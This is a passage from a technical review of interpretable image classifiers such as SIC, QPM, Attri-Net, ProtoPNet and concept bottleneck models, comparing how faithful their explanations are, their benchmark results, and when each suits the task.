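Their proof that SIC satisfies all six treats the pixel weights as fixed. But in a B-cos network the weights change with the image, so the sensitivity rule can fail. For example, a single B-cos unit might have the direction (1, 0) and the input (3, 4). The input has length 5 and its cosine with the direction is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The weights for this input are (0.6, 0), so the two features contribute 1.8 and 0. Changing the second feature from 4 to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3, even though that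 feature's contribution was 0.

The contributions still add up exactly to the output, but they don't show what would happen if part of the image changed, which a developer checking for shortcuts needs to know. In Attri-Net's head, by contrast, the weights are fixed, so if a cell has a nonzero value but contributes zero, it doesn't affect the head's output.

Tests can measure how well explanations match a model's behaviour. FunnyBirds is a set of artificial pictures of 50 bird species that differ in five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Researchers can remove or swap a part and compare the change in the model's prediction with the explanation. The table shows Wolf and colleagues' results, where 1 is the best score.

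| Measure | ProtoPNet | BagNet | B-cos | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Background independence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Completeness here combines four tests of whether the explanation includes the parts the model needs. Correctness compares the importance the explanation assigns to each part with the effect of removing that part. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different classes highlight different parts.

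ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 supports the criticism of its heat maps. SIC does much better, but BagNet scores higher than SIC on every measure except completeness. BagNet provides no global explanation, though, and these artificial birds suit it because small patches are enough to identify each part. On real photos the order changes:

| Model | Dog breeds | Lung opacity in X-rays | Everyday objects |
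|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 87.2% | 79.8% | 96.7% |
| B-cos | 85.5% | 78.7% | 96.9% |
| SIC | 83.5% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 74.7% | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| BagNet | 62.3% | 77.7% | 94.6% |

The column for everyday objects is not very informative, because a model that always answers "no" scores between 90% and 95% if a photo contains one or two of the 20 classes and accuracy counts every yes-or-no answer. The dog breeds separate the models better, but ProtoPNet's result depends heavily on how it was trained. It scored 49.2% with its default settings and 74.7% with a later training recipe. Wolf and colleagues searched extensively for good settings for SIC, so the remaining gap may partly reflect the extra tuning.

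SIC is limited on multi-label data, such as X-rays with several findings, because only images with a single label can become support images. If most patients with edema also have an enlarged heart, the support images for edema come from the minority without one.

### Five features per class

Norrenbrock and colleagues' QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) gives the shortest description of a class. It represents each class by five features from a shared set of 50, and all the weights are 1. For a class with the feature set $S_c$, the score is

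$$y_c = \sum_{j \in S_c} f_j$$

There is no intercept. Fifty features allow more than two million different sets of five, which is plenty even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photos.

QPM starts from an ordinary trained network with 2,048 features. An optimisation program then chooses the 50 features and assigns five to each class by maximising

$$\sum_{c,d} A_{cd} W_{cd} s_d \;-\; s^{\top} R\, s \;+\; b^{\top} s$$

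Here $s_d$ is 1 if the program keeps feature $d$, and $W_{cd}$ is 1 if it assigns that feature to class $c$. The matrix $A$ contains the correlation between each feature and each class. $R$ penalises pairs of similar features, and $b$ favours features that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five features. For the birds, a solver that relaxes some of the constraints to save time usually finds the assignment in less than four hours. Norrenbrock and colleagues report a result within 1% of the optimum. They then fix the assignment and train the network further, so that each feature adapts to the classes that share it.

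Two classes are easy to compare in this form. QPM's descriptions of Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in the one for the head. The four shared features cancel when we subtract the scores:

$$y_{\text{Rottweiler}} - y_{\text{Doberman}} = f_{\text{Rottweiler head}} - f_{\text{Doberman head}}$$

If the photo doesn't show the head, both values are small and the model has almost nothing to separate the breeds. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photo of a Doberman, with its head out of view, that QPM classified as a Rottweiler. A reader of the global explanation could have predicted that such photos would be hard to classify.

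Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species that are most alike according to human annotations and compared this similarity with QPM's. QPM's similarity for these pairs was 47.9% of the human value, a higher share than for any other model they tested. QPM measures the similarity of two classes as the number of features they share divided by five, so the species in these pairs share only a little over two features on average.

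The table lists the accuracies and, for the bird data, the number of features. ProtoPool is a prototype model whose classes share prototypes, and Q-SENN is an earlier model from Norrenbrock's group.

| Model | Features in total | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 79.4% | 87.5% | – |
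| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 82.0% | 86.5% | – |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

QPM loses at most 1.9 percentage points against the black box, which is small given that it reduces 2,048 features per class to five. The figures for ProtoPool may be too low, because Norrenbrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results. They also cropped every bird photo to a hand-drawn box around the bird, so the bird results don't apply to uncropped photos.

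QPM's weakness is that its features have no names, so a person has to guess what each one represents from images in which it is strong. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that a single feature may respond to several unrelated things, and they didn't measure whether features match human concepts. QPM can show where a feature is active, since each feature is the average of a coarse map over the image. But these maps come from a deep network, so the locations they show are open to the same doubt as ProtoPNet's.

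The weights are all 1, so they also don't show which of the five features matters most in practice. A feature that is strong in every photo of a class looks the same in the list as one that is strong in a tenth of them. Adding five numbers, each feature's average over the class, would fix this.

### Named concepts and learned attributes

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models use features that people have named in advance. A network predicts whether each concept, such as "red eye" or "long bill", is present in the image, and a second model predicts the class from these concept scores. If the second model is linear, its weights form a table like Molnar's table for cervical cancer.

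Class centres work well here because the average of a named concept is easy to understand. The next table uses invented numbers for a model that recognises the bronzed cowbird, a black bird with red eyes.

| Concept | Weight | Average, other birds | Average, bronzed cowbird | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.40 |
| Black body | 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Long bill | −2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

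The bird dataset also contains class centres based on human labels. For each species and each of 312 attributes, it records the share of photos in which people saw the attribute. If people saw a red eye in 90% of the photos of a species but the model's average score for that attribute is 0.4, the concept detector doesn't work properly for that species.

The main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images. Label-free versions use a model trained on images and text instead, but Norrenbrock and colleagues say these versions have poor accuracy and compactness. The tables can also become long. A linear head with 312 concepts and 200 species has 62,400 weights, and researchers disagree about whether a person can still interpret such a model.

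Wolf and colleagues point out that concept models don't show where in the image a concept is. A concept's name also doesn't guarantee that its score measures only that concept. If the network and the head train together, the score for "red eye" may also rise when the image shows the bird's usual habitat, because that helps the classification. The table would still show the eye as the reason for the decision.

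Two other systems learn their concepts without concept labels. FLINT (2021) trains an interpreter alongside the classifier. The interpreter computes a small set of attributes from the classifier's hidden layers and passes them to a linear head. Training penalises the interpreter for using many attributes at once and for disagreeing with the classifier. Since the classifier makes the prediction, the explanation is accurate only when the two agree. If they disagree on 5 of 100 images, the interpreter explains an answer the classifier didn't give for those five.

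MCPNet (2024) learns concepts at several depths of the network and compares an image's pattern of concept responses with the typical pattern of each class, so it is closer to a nearest-class-mean classifier than to a linear head. People still have to work out what the learned concepts mean in both systems, as they do with QPM's features.

### The descriptions side by side

| Model | Shown for each class | What adds up exactly to the score | Location | Labels besides the class |
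|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 2 average maps and 100 weights | Weighted map | For the class and for each image | None; marked regions for guidance |
| ProtoPNet | About 10 patches | Weighted similarities | For each image, unreliable | None |
| PIP-Net | About 12 patches for birds | Weighted prototypes | For each image, unreliable | None |
| SIC | 3 training images | 3 similarities and a constant | Pixel maps for each image | None |
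| QPM | 5 features | 5 features | Coarse maps for each image | None |
| Concept bottleneck with a linear head | 1 weight per concept | Weighted concept scores | None | Concepts |

All six have an exact last step that follows a deep network nobody can read, so the choice depends mostly on which intermediate result a person can check. Anyone can compare a counterfactual X-ray with the original or decide whether a bird has a red eye, but checking what QPM's feature 17 stands for is much harder.

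The accuracy figures don't support a ranking of all six models, because the models performed different tasks. Attri-Net's AUC on CheXpert was 0.002 below that of a ResNet50, but that task had only five yes-or-no labels. The experiments don't show how accurate it would be with 200 species of birds, and its generator would have to run 200 times for every photo.

### Was Attri-Net the first of its kind?

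In their 2024 preprint, Sun and colleagues write that Attri-Net is, to their knowledge, "the first inherently interpretable model that provides both local and global faithful explanations". Taken literally, this is wrong, because any logistic regression on readable features has exact weights for the whole model and exact contributions for each prediction. The claim makes sense only for deep networks that classify images.

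ProtoPNet is a problem even for that narrower reading. The preprint lists prototype networks among the inherently interpretable models, which it says people generally consider faithful by definition, and names ProtoPNet's prototypes as a possible global explanation. Together with ProtoPNet's local explanations, these points cover everything in the claim. The XProtoNet paper, which the preprint doesn't cite, had also applied prototypes to chest X-rays by 2021 and has "global and local explanations" in its title.

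Sun and colleagues could answer that prototype heat maps often aren't faithful. This is a reasonable defence, but they would be holding ProtoPNet to a stricter standard than Attri-Net, whose guarantee covers only the step from the attribution map to the prediction. If only the last step has to be faithful, ProtoPNet achieved this before Attri-Net did. Neither model qualifies if faithfulness has to cover the whole path from the pixels to the prediction.

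FLINT, from 2021, is a weaker counterexample because its local and global explanations come from an interpreter that only approximates the classifier. A developer could use the interpreter itself to make the predictions, and the explanations would then describe exactly how the attributes lead to each prediction.

A year later, Wolf and colleagues make a similar claim for SIC. They compare five models, not including Attri-Net, and find that only SIC provides local, global and faithful explanations.

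Sun and colleagues also claim, more specifically, that Attri-Net is to their knowledge the first method with global spatial explanations, which show where in the image the evidence lies. This claim needs qualification too, because Haufe and colleagues discussed brain maps of linear classifiers in 2013 and Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heat maps of deep networks in 2019. But those brain maps describe classifiers without a deep network, and the heat maps come from a post-hoc method. Attri-Net combines a deep network with an average picture that, multiplied by the weights, gives the exact mean logit of a class. None of the other models in the table does this, so the specific claim is much easier to defend than the general one.

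### When averaging pictures works

The average picture is useful only if the same pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. A developer can check this before relying on the class centres, by comparing the strength of the average map with the average strength of the individual maps:

$$r = \frac{\lVert v \rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert M(x) \rVert_2^2}$$

If all $N$ maps in a class are identical, $r$ is 1. If each map has one equally strong spot and the spots are spread evenly over 40 cells, $r$ is 1/40, or 0.025. For the patients with cardiomegaly in the four-region example, who differ only in the text tag, $r$ is 0.83. The check takes almost no extra computation because it needs only the running totals for the mean and the spread.

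A low value may occur because the signs appear in different places, or because they appear in the same place but only in some patients. The standard deviation map helps distinguish these cases because it is spread over a wide area in the first and concentrated in the second.

Frontal chest X-rays are aligned well enough to average for the heart, but less clearly so for findings that can occur anywhere in the lungs. Photos of dogs blur when averaged, and cropping each photo to a box around the dog would standardize its position and size but not its pose. Software can align some images first. For example, brain researchers routinely warp scans to a common template before comparing them. Prototypes, support images and concepts don't need alignment, because they record that a part is present even if its position changes.

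Sun and colleagues tested centres and weights only on chest X-rays. They also plan to try retina photographs and tissue slides. The slides would be the harder test because cells have no fixed place on them.

Related methods already work on data other than images. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the classification of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, by their similarity to prototypes, which are segments of real recordings. It covers 71 diagnostic labels, and the clinicians who reviewed its prototypes rated them as representative and clear. Class averages might also suit ECGs, at least for signs that appear in every heartbeat, because software can line up the beats at their highest peak.

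### Which description to choose

For aligned images with a few yes-or-no findings, class centres and weights are the best choice. They summarise every training image, show where the evidence lies and need no extra labels. They are especially good at revealing a common shortcut in a fixed place. Suppose a tag appears on half of the positive X-rays and doesn't affect which images SIC selects. There is then a 12.5% chance that none of SIC's three support images has the tag. If only 2% of the positive X-rays have it, the chance is 94%.

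QPM is more practical for photos with many similar classes. A person can't realistically compare 200 pairs of average pictures, but can quickly see from a list of five features what separates two species. To find out what each feature responds to, the developer should still look at many images for it, including some from classes that don't use it.

SIC suits a task with few classes in which the position of objects varies and the developer wants to see real examples. Its support images retain details that an average would blur. Three images can't represent every subgroup of a class, so the developer should try more and see whether new patterns appear.

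A concept bottleneck is worth the labelling effort when people need to discuss the model in words or correct its intermediate results. It is a poor tool for finding unexpected shortcuts. For example, its table has no row for a text tag unless someone thought to add one, but the tag can still affect the prediction by raising another concept's score.

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net are harder to recommend for checking a model because their heat maps may mark the wrong part of the image. A developer who uses them anyway can test whether a marked patch matters by covering it and measuring the prototype's similarity again.

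All of these models need some training of their own. A developer who must keep an existing network unchanged can cluster its local explanations or fit the k-means prototypes from *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models without Retraining* to its features, although the prototypes describe a new classifier rather than the original network.
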